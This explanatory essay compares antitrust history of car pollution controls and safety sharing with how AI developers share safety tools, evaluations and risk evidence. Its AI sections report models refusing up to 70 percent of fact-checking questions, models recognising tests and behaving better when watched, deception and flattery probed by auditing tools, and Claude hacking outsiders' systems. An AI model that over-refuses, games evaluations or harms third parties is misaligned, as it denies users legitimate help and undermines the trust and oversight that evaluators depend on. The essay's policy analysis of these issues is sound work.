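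Nearly all the benefit of a car's pollution controls goes to other people, because one car's exhaust makes almost no difference to the air its own driver breathes.

### What the carmakers agreed

In early 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, mixed gasoline vapor, nitrogen oxides and ozone in a plastic chamber, shone ultraviolet light on them and produced smog. Government lawyers recounted the discovery in a confidential memorandum, which Representative Burton released in the Congressional Record (1971). The discovery made cars a main suspected cause of smog in Los Angeles, and California officials pressed the industry to act.

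GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors signed a cross-licence dated July 1, 1955, that let them use each other's pollution-control patents without paying royalties. Seven smaller firms, including Studebaker and Mack, were also parties. The carmakers' trade association administered the agreement, and members exchanged technical data through an engineering committee.

Judge Manuel Real wrote in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that the arrangement also barred each company from releasing information about a finished device, or announcing that it would use one, unless the others agreed.

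The Justice Department also alleged that the companies had agreed to install smog devices only on a common date and to appraise outside inventors' patents jointly. If one company licensed an outsider's patent, the others were allegedly to get equally good terms. Fifteen states repeated these charges in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). Joint appraisal would have kept inventors from using competition among the four companies to get better terms, because they would in effect have faced a single buyer.

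### The alleged delays

Some gas leaks past an engine's pistons into the crankcase, and older cars vented it into the air. A positive crankcase ventilation device feeds this gas back into the engine to burn. According to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, GM developed the device, which cost buyers $5 to $10. The average American car built in 1966 was worth about $2,000, so the device added at most half a percent.

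Carmakers fitted the smog device to cars sold in California from the 1961 model year and to cars sold elsewhere from 1963. The states alleged that the companies could have fitted it nationwide for 1962, and that some were willing to, but that they agreed in 1961 to wait. The states also alleged that the companies agreed in late 1962 and 1963 to delay an improved version that California had indicated it would require.

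The government also alleged that executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that they gave way only because outside companies had developed similar devices. W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry were among the outside companies with such devices, but Detroit's carmakers rejected both firms' systems and used two of their own.

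Plaintiffs in the private lawsuits that followed claimed much longer delays. They said basic crankcase ventilation was ready by the 1960 model year, three years before it was introduced nationally, and that closed crankcase controls were delayed seven years, from the 1961 to the 1968 model year. No court tested these dates. By 1973 the plaintiffs had conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay in developing devices, which left only the claim that the companies had delayed installing them.

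### The companies' defence

The defendants jointly answered the states in General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), arguing that they had started cooperating before any law regulated emissions and without any customer demand for controls. A device raised the price of a car and affected its engine without making the car easier to sell. They also said that regulators needed the industry's help with technical problems such as finding a workable way to measure emissions.

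The carmakers' best evidence was that they fitted crankcase ventilation to California cars two model years before the state required it, and to cars in the rest of the country five model years before the first federal emission standards. This rules out the simplest version of the charge, that carmakers did nothing until the law forced them to. But California had in 1959 ordered its health department to develop standards, so the companies could see regulation coming. They extended the device to the rest of the country in the same model year that California made it compulsory.

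### The consent decree

A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). Government lawyers had recommended criminal charges in the memorandum that Burton released. The department instead filed a civil suit on January 10, 1969, and asked for no damages.

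The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. The court approved the consent decree on October 29, 1969, according to its later judgment, though the companies' brief gives November 29. The companies admitted nothing, and the judge made no findings of fact. Hammond Chaffetz, a lawyer for GM, later told a court that the purpose of the settlement had been to end the litigation and let the company's experts return to work on pollution.

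The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reproduces the decree, whose main terms distinguished harmful from useful cooperation.

| The companies could not | They could still |
|---|---|
| Agree to delay devices or restrict each other's installation dates | Set their own dates |
| Cross-license patents they had not yet obtained | License specific patents that already existed |
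| Exchange confidential applied research | Exchange basic research and information about test methods |
| Tell regulators jointly whether they could meet a standard | Do so if the agency gave written permission |

The decree also gave the companies 120 days to leave the 1955 agreement, and ordered them to license the patents it covered, free of charge, to anyone who asked. The government therefore did not object to free licensing itself, but it banned the companies from promising each other their future patents. Giving away a finished invention does not weaken a company's original reason for making it, but promising to give away future inventions removes much of the reward for working on them.

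States, cities and individuals then sued for damages and for orders requiring the carmakers to fit controls to old cars at their own expense. An appeals court rejected the damage claims, and in 1973 Real dismissed the remaining claims in 34 lawsuits. He held that antitrust law exists to protect competition, whereas smog came from cars the companies had sold in competition with each other. He added that the cross-licence itself was not illegal. No court in these cases decided whether the carmakers had conspired.

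The plaintiffs told Real that the carmakers were by then "competing like crazy". The decree may have helped, but it cannot explain all of the competition, because federal emission standards were also becoming much stricter.

### Free licences or collusion?

A free cross-licence can slow research even if nobody intends it to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollution control costs $10 million to develop and that the law will soon require it on every car. A company that developed and patented it could charge three rivals $5 million each and make a $5 million profit. Under a free cross-licence, it would collect nothing and would have spent $10 million more than its rivals, so each company would do best to wait for another to pay for the research.

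Demand from buyers can offset this loss. Volvo could share its belt design for free and still hope to sell more cars, because the belt protected the person who bought the car. But in a city with three million cars, someone who buys a car with a pollution control pays for the whole device and gets only a tiny fraction of the benefit from the cleaner air. Real cited a theory that industry works hard on such problems only when the government adds a profit motive.

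These incentives explain slow research well, but they don't fully explain the delay in fitting crankcase ventilation. GM had finished the device by 1961, so no carmaker needed a reward for inventing it. It was also cheap, and cars in California already had it. Lack of demand explains why nobody hurried to fit it elsewhere, but carmakers would have had no reason to agree to wait unless some company wanted to go first.

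The veto on announcements suggests that the companies saw some value in going first, perhaps in publicity or goodwill with regulators. A company that moved early would also have shown regulators that its rivals could do the same. Each company therefore had a reason to want the others bound by the agreement, even if it had no plans to move early itself.

Free licensing and a lack of demand are probably enough to explain the carmakers' weak effort in the 1950s. Collusion better explains the national delay in crankcase ventilation, which lasted about one model year if the states were right. The evidence of collusion consists of allegations, the prosecutors' memorandum and Real's description of the veto, and the companies never had to answer it at trial.

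The history of exhaust controls supports the explanation based on incentives. Outside firms could earn money only by selling a device, and according to the government, they built one while the carmakers were calling it impossible. California's coming requirement also gave these firms a market. Some rivalry over methods remained among the carmakers despite their cooperation, since Chrysler insisted on modifying the engine instead of adding a device.

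### Did antitrust law block joint work on airbags?

Invention & Technology claims that strict antitrust laws prevented carmakers from cooperating on airbags in the 1960s, and that Ford and GM therefore duplicated much of each other's work. The magazine cites no case, letter or legal advice.

The smog decree cannot have been the obstacle, because it came a year after Ford and its supplier Eaton had finished their feasibility work, and it limited the sharing of patents and research only for pollution controls. General antitrust law did apply to airbags, and a long grand jury investigation of one joint engineering programme would have made company lawyers nervous about starting another. The carmakers made a similar argument about smog in their brief, saying that continuing to cooperate after the government sued would have exposed their engineers to possible prosecution.

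Antitrust law may have discouraged GM and Ford from a joint airbag project, but it did not prevent all cooperation. Ford worked closely with Eaton, which ran a multimillion-dollar airbag study while Ford set the design requirements and conducted crash tests. If the product had succeeded, Eaton could in principle have sold it to GM as well, as Bosch later sold anti-lock brakes to Mercedes's competitors. GM and Ford also had different goals, since GM hoped to protect every seat while Ford and Eaton concentrated on the right front passenger.

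The decree did affect safety policy by limiting joint statements about federal safety standards as well as emissions. In 1969, before the decree, manufacturers had unanimously told the government that its first target date for airbags, January 1, 1972, was impossible. Afterward, each of the four defendants generally had to speak for itself about what it could build and when. Within a year, GM announced a plan for a million cars with airbags. Edward Cole's enthusiasm may fully explain the plan, but a joint position would have made it harder to announce.

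The limits on joint statements and on exchanging confidential research were due to expire after ten years unless the government asked to keep them. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the court withdrew its approval of a deal not to renew them because the Justice Department and the companies had skipped a required procedure. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then explicitly allowed lawful joint research and joint statements to regulators. For another five years, it kept the ban on agreements to delay smog devices.

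Carmakers' 2016 pledge on automatic emergency braking avoided this problem because it set a deadline and left any company free to act sooner. The smog companies had allegedly agreed that none of them would act before a set date.

### Volvo's crash research and Toyota's model of the body

In 2019 Volvo opened a free online library called the E.V.A. Initiative, short for "Equal Vehicles for All". It contains research based on crashes the company has investigated since the 1970s, which by its count involved more than 40,000 cars and 70,000 people. Volvo emphasized injuries that affect women more than men, such as whiplash, because crash tests have mostly used dummies modeled on men. Car and Driver, as quoted by Truth or Fiction, reported that universities and rival carmakers could use the material.

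Volvo released research papers but kept most of the underlying crash records private. Many of the papers had already appeared at conferences or in journals. Gathering them made them easier to find, but there is no good evidence that a rival changed a car because of them. Volvo gave up little by releasing the papers, since it had already built much of what it learned into its own cars.

In January 2021, Toyota made its Total Human Model for Safety (THUMS) free. THUMS is a detailed computer model of the body, with bones, organs and other soft tissue. Engineers use it to simulate injuries that a crash-test dummy cannot measure, such as damage to internal organs. Toyota had licensed the model for a fee since launching it in 2000.

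According to Toyota, more than 100 carmakers, suppliers, universities and other organizations had used THUMS before it became free. Free access probably mattered most to universities and small firms, because large carmakers could easily afford the fee. Users still need expensive simulation software and people who know how to run it. Nobody has measured whether the free release led to safer cars, and any effect would be hard to separate from the effects of engineers' other work.

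Volvo's and Toyota's releases were unlike the smog agreement. Both companies gave away completed work, asked for no veto over how others used it, and made no promise to share future designs.

### The crumple-zone patent

Daimler-Benz applied for German patent 854 157 on January 23, 1951. According to the German patent office (DPMA, 2017), Daimler-Benz engineer Béla Barényi divided the car body into a stiff passenger cell and softer zones at the front and rear. The soft zones crumple in a crash and absorb energy, so the people inside slow down less violently. Barényi had rejected the common belief that a safe car should be as rigid as possible.

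The idea first went into production in 1959, eight years after the patent application. German patents then lasted eighteen years, so this one would have expired in early 1969. The Auto Channel (2009), in an article that reads like company history, credits the patent with transforming the industry. The available records do not show whether Daimler-Benz charged other carmakers to use the patent, let them use it for free or enforced it, so this case offers no evidence about the effects of sharing.

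### When sharing speeds adoption

Sharing a technology can speed its adoption only if rivals lack the knowledge or permission to use it. Members of the smog agreement had both, but they had no reason to fit the devices, and a free licence could not give them one. When a feature mainly protects other people, that reason usually has to come from a law, a safety rating or a public commitment.

It also matters whether a company agrees to share an invention before or after making it. Free access to a finished invention helps rivals and does little harm to future research, as long as inventors don't expect to have to give away everything they make. Promises to share future inventions are riskier. They make the most sense for work that no single firm could profitably sell, such as test methods, or where buyers or the government pay for the research in some other way.

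Companies that share must also each remain free to fit a device before the others do, advertise it and buy a better one from an outsider. If they need a common date, it should be a public deadline that any of them can beat.

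## Sharing safety methods and selling safety in AI

AI developers, like carmakers, have to decide how much protection to add before the law requires it and whether to let rivals copy it. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with making an AI system safe.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published one of the few figures for the extra computing power that safety requires. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some launches up to 16 percent of total computing power went to a system that checks material against the company's safety rules. If the total means all the computing needed to run the product, checking added 16 units to every 84 used to serve users, an increase of 19 percent. This was a peak, since OpenAI often starts with strict rules and heavy checking and adjusts them later.

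The tax also includes delays and lost sales. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes examples that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave in an October 2026 reply to a critic. They include delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology questions very strictly, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the US Department of War. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after their models misbehaved.

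Releasing a safety method for free removes only part of a rival's cost of using it. In a hypothetical example, a monitoring system costs $20 million to develop and $5 million a year to run. A rival that gets it for free pays $5 million in the first year instead of $25 million. But if neither customers nor the law reward the rival for running it, the rival still loses $5 million a year. Carmakers had the same problem with smog devices.

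### Safety work that rivals can use

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values and priorities the model should have. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to produce artificial training examples and to rank the model's answers. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 under a CC0 licence, which lets anyone copy or change it without payment or credit.

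Some of Claude's constitution was public before Anthropic published it. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user named Richard Weiss extracted a long description of Claude's values from the model in late 2025. Anthropic soon confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training. The published version is roughly 26,000 words long.

A rival can download the constitution in seconds, but it would still have to build the training process that makes a model follow it and the tests that show whether the model does. No other developer is known to have trained a model on the constitution, though one could do so without telling anyone because the licence doesn't require credit.

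Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, has been adopted more widely. The company released it in October 2025 as open-source software under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. One AI model, the auditor, simulates situations in which the model being tested might deceive or flatter its user, or help with something harmful. Another model, the judge, reads the transcripts and scores them for bad behavior.

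Petri finds problems but does not fix them, so a rival would have to work out why its model misbehaved and retrain it. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes meant to make this less likely, along with 70 new scenarios. An add-on to the third version tests the model with the instructions and software that surround it in real use.

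The best evidence of adoption comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic reports that the institute built tests with a pre-release version of Petri and later made the tool a major part of its checks on whether models would sabotage AI research. This shows that outsiders found Petri useful, but not that rival AI companies did.

Anthropic has since handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral. Cornell's crash researchers had a similar concern in 1955, when they declined to take money from Ford alone.

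In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open safety classifier that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. It comes in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy it. Most classifiers learn from thousands of labeled examples, so changing the rules means retraining them. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy along with the text to be judged, then gives a verdict and the reasoning behind it. A games forum, for instance, could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating and later change it without retraining the model.

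A company that adopts the classifiers still has to write its policies, run the models and decide what to do with the results. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the open models. The open models are also too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its similar internal system should examine. In March 2026 OpenAI helped with the policy writing by publishing ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

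The chat platform Discord and two smaller firms helped test the classifiers, as did ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes open safety tools. ROOST said this was the second time a major technology company had openly released critical safety software through it. These testers are mostly potential users rather than competing AI developers, and testing a tool is weaker evidence than relying on it. The classifiers also deal mainly with harmful content, a small part of what AI safety researchers worry about.

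In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts, which avoided errors but made the models less useful. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, while its reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better.

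A third company gained no right to join these tests. To repeat them, it would have needed its own tests and an agreement with a competitor. But the exercise produced findings that neither company could edit in its own favor. Anthropic adapted its automated auditors for the exercise a few months before releasing Petri, so some of the work probably reached other developers indirectly.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is an older example of freely licensed safety technology, with much clearer results. Microsoft developed the software in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, to find known images of child sexual abuse. PhotoDNA turns an image gray, divides it into a grid and converts the changes in brightness into a numerical signature. Resizing the image hardly changes the signature, so a company can recognize a resized copy by comparing its signature with those of known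 illegal images.

Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA for free to organizations it approves. Unlike a patent owner, it keeps the details confidential, because they could help people evade detection. A company that adopts PhotoDNA still has to obtain the lists, connect the software to its systems, and review and report what it finds. Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2011 and Twitter in 2013.

American law requires companies to report such images when they find them but not to search for them, so a legal requirement does not explain why companies adopted this method. The images are illegal and repel users and advertisers, and a platform loses almost no legitimate business by removing them. Few AI safety measures are so clearly in a company's own interest.

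### Where sharing stops

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw measurements from training, the computing power used for each kind of work, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

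The public can read this conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they mattered, but it found some of them hard to describe without revealing the information.

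A carmaker that shares a seat belt design helps its rivals protect passengers without helping them build faster cars. Sharing evidence about the risk from AI often helps rivals improve both safety and performance, because that risk depends on how capable the models are and how quickly they improve. To prove that AI has doubled the pace of its research, a company may have to reveal which tasks its models do well, where it spends computing power and which training methods work best. A competitor could use the same facts to decide what to copy.

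Some safety methods also improve the product directly. In 2022 Long Ouyang and other OpenAI researchers published *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, which describes training a model on people's rankings of its answers. The training made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. They reduced the loss by mixing in some of the original training material. Yet people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a model with 175 billion that had not received this training.

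The method therefore made the model more useful to users. OpenAI used a similar method to make ChatGPT, which started a commercial race. A developer that publishes such a method can make its rivals' models both easier to control and more powerful, so even a company that cares only about safety can reasonably withhold some safety research.

But a company that cares only about its lead would withhold the same things. In Britain, members of Parliament have asked for access that would help tell the two motives apart. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the full METR report, and Anthropic declined, saying that publishing the missing parts could help other developers. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied that this was no reason to refuse a confidential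 copy and asked for one by December 11.

Byrne's point is strong because a parliamentary committee does not train AI models. Giving more people access would still make a leak more likely. But if Anthropic also refuses confidential access, the risk of helping competitors will be a less convincing explanation.

### Whether a safe leader pulls rivals upward

Anthropic's main argument for developing its own advanced AI is what Amodei calls the "race to the top". It hopes to raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. Amodei argues that this works far better if the company is among the leaders, because rivals can ignore a cautious company with weak products.

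Published safety policies are the best evidence for the argument. In September 2023 Anthropic issued the first responsible scaling policy, which described dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the protections the company would need before going further. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such policies, and by 2025 at least twelve had, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. A 2025 California law, SB 53, then required the largest developers to have such a policy.

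The idea spread from one company to state law in about two years, much faster than the three-point belt did. Anthropic's example probably helped, since the later policies resemble its own. But governments were also pressing for such commitments after 2023, and OpenAI may already have been working on its framework.

Developers then loosened the policies. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its policy to let it relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed this change and Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research among actions that he said cast doubt on its commitment to safety. Amodei replied that the policy changes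 were necessary for flexibility and that the spending was ordinary business.

The practice of publishing a safety policy spread most easily. The promise to stop would have required the greatest sacrifice, and it did not last even at the company that started the practice. The carmakers' 2016 braking pledge was much less ambitious, but it had a measurable target and all twenty companies met it.

A company in the race to the top also faces a conflict, because it must stay near the front to have influence and so cannot accept an alignment tax large enough to make it fall behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document Anthropic filed before its first public share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company does not plan to slow development unilaterally and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. If this is right, Anthropic's example can raise the industry's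 standards only in ways that keep the company competitive.

### Whether safety sells

According to Fortune, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a securities filing of November 2, 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. This growth shows that a company known for safety can attract customers, but Anthropic also sold some of the most capable models available, especially for writing software.

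The slowdown during the year is a better clue to what customers wanted. Revenue grew about 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, down from about 144 percent the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the change mainly to products: users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and there were problems over how long Anthropic kept data from users of its Fable model. He also mentions that demand may be seasonal.

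This is one commentator's interpretation, and safety could have played some part. Calvin's list includes a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems, which may have reduced trust in the company. But Anthropic's general reputation for safety did not collapse between June and September, so changes in the products explain the slowdown more easily. Volvo's U.S. sales also fell by more than half while people still thought of it as the safe brand.

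Safety is also harder to separate from quality in AI than in cars. A business that lets an AI model work on its files wants one that does not delete them, leak them or follow instructions hidden in a web page. These protections benefit the buyer, who would call such a model reliable. But filters that stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon mainly protect other people, and the customer may notice them only when they block a harmless question.

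Anthropic's revenue therefore cannot show how much customers pay for the second kind of protection. Economists would need something like the used-car comparison for airbags, which looked at the same car model with and without them. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI, and until someone does, the safest guess is that customers pay for reliability and tolerate the other protections as long as the AI model is good enough.

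Critics argue that safety claims are a form of marketing, often saying that warnings about dangerous AI advertise how powerful the product is. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, and Mowshowitz thought the document as a whole played the danger down so that Anthropic would look like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic was not trying to sell shares by sounding dangerous.

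Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal form as consistent with a commitment to safety, because the company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. But the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the general votes, and Mowshowitz reports that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Investors who buy the shares because of the trust may get less protection than they expect.

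Amodei answered the charge of marketing by pointing to the list of costly decisions, though he acknowledged that people could find an ulterior motive for each one. Costly actions are better evidence than advertisements, which is why Volvo's seat belts tell us more about the company than its staged monster-truck commercial does. But the list came from the head of Anthropic, and some of the decisions had other causes. Mowshowitz does not regard them as schemes, but he thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them.

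### Cars and AI compared

| Point | Cars | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private or external benefit | Belts and airbags protect mainly the people inside, and automatic braking also protects others | Reliability benefits the customer, while limits on weapons help and on loss of control benefit mainly others |
| Outside testing | A laboratory can buy the car and crash it | Outsiders can test released models, but need permission to examine unreleased ones, training or monitoring |
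| Speed of change | A design may last for decades | A model may be out of date within months |
| Common suppliers | Firms such as Bosch and Autoliv sell the same equipment to many carmakers | Leading developers build most of their own safeguards |
| Regulation | National rules with physical tests | Mostly duties to publish policies and report incidents |

Protections against the most serious AI dangers are more like smog devices, which mainly benefit other people, than Volvo's seat belt, which protected the buyer. If a more carefully controlled AI model prevents a catastrophe, the customer who chose it gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Customers alone are therefore unlikely to reward developers for such protections.

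Outside testing could change this, as crash ratings did for braking systems, but those ratings depended on simple tests that anyone could repeat. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that outsiders could confirm or refute. The companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An AI model may also learn to recognize a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program diesel cars to recognize an emissions test.

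METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outsider can learn about a company's safety claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

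The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. This is like judging a car's crash protection by reading the manufacturer's own test results. Anthropic could also have removed passages or stopped publication, though it did neither.

The November investigation had far better access, and it showed why access matters. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was technically defensible, but it left out how close the company was to a factor of two.

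In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models. A METR review from May (2026) had found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

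Anthropic has since gone further than its rivals are known to have gone. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news article (春夏冬, 2026), reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement could not work. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

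Every review criticized Anthropic in public, which suggests that friendship has not silenced METR. The objection about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can remove its evaluators, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic change a model or delay a release.

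All this is harder because AI models change quickly. METR published its assessment of the July 15 models sixteen weeks later, after Anthropic had released a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers who study cars can wait years for crashes to accumulate because the equipment on the road stays much the same, and even then they get things wrong, as the early estimates for anti-lock brakes show. An AI safety method may work on this year's model and fail on the next, so evidence from the field can go out of date before anyone has collected enough of it.

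AI also has no equivalent of Bosch, which spread anti-lock brakes by selling them to competing carmakers. The leading developers share suppliers of chips and data centers, but those suppliers sell computing power, not safeguards. Meridian Labs and ROOST can distribute shared tools, though as nonprofits they earn little or nothing when another developer adopts one. A company that sold monitoring to several developers could spread good practice quickly, but it would need deep access to their models, and competitors might hesitate to give that access to the same company.

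### Developers' calls for binding rules

Several AI developers asked for regulation in 2026, whereas American carmakers had challenged it in court. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In the second part, published in November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each leading company. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

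A binding rule would solve the problem a cautious company has under competition. A developer will not accept a 60-day delay alone if it would lose its lead, but if every developer has to wait, none of them falls behind. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule while refusing to do the same thing voluntarily.

The main objection is that such rules protect established companies from new ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The argument has some force because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If assessments hypothetically cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, but half at one with $100 million.

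Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A waiting period would also mainly affect the companies with the strongest models. The objection is more convincing against rules that only a large company could meet, or that apply to everyone regardless of risk.

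It is also more convincing against some of Anthropic's private proposals. A draft bill that the company shared with Congress leaked in the fall of 2026. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but was not sure it was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation. Calvin added that the bill seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's system. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

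Anthropic has a stronger record on SB 53. Amodei writes that the company supported the bill when AI regulation was politically unpopular and argued for a stricter version than the one that passed. Supporting a particular law that will bind the company is much better evidence that it wants regulation than a general call for rules, which is easy to make while no bill is close to passing. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it to regulate the most advanced AI.
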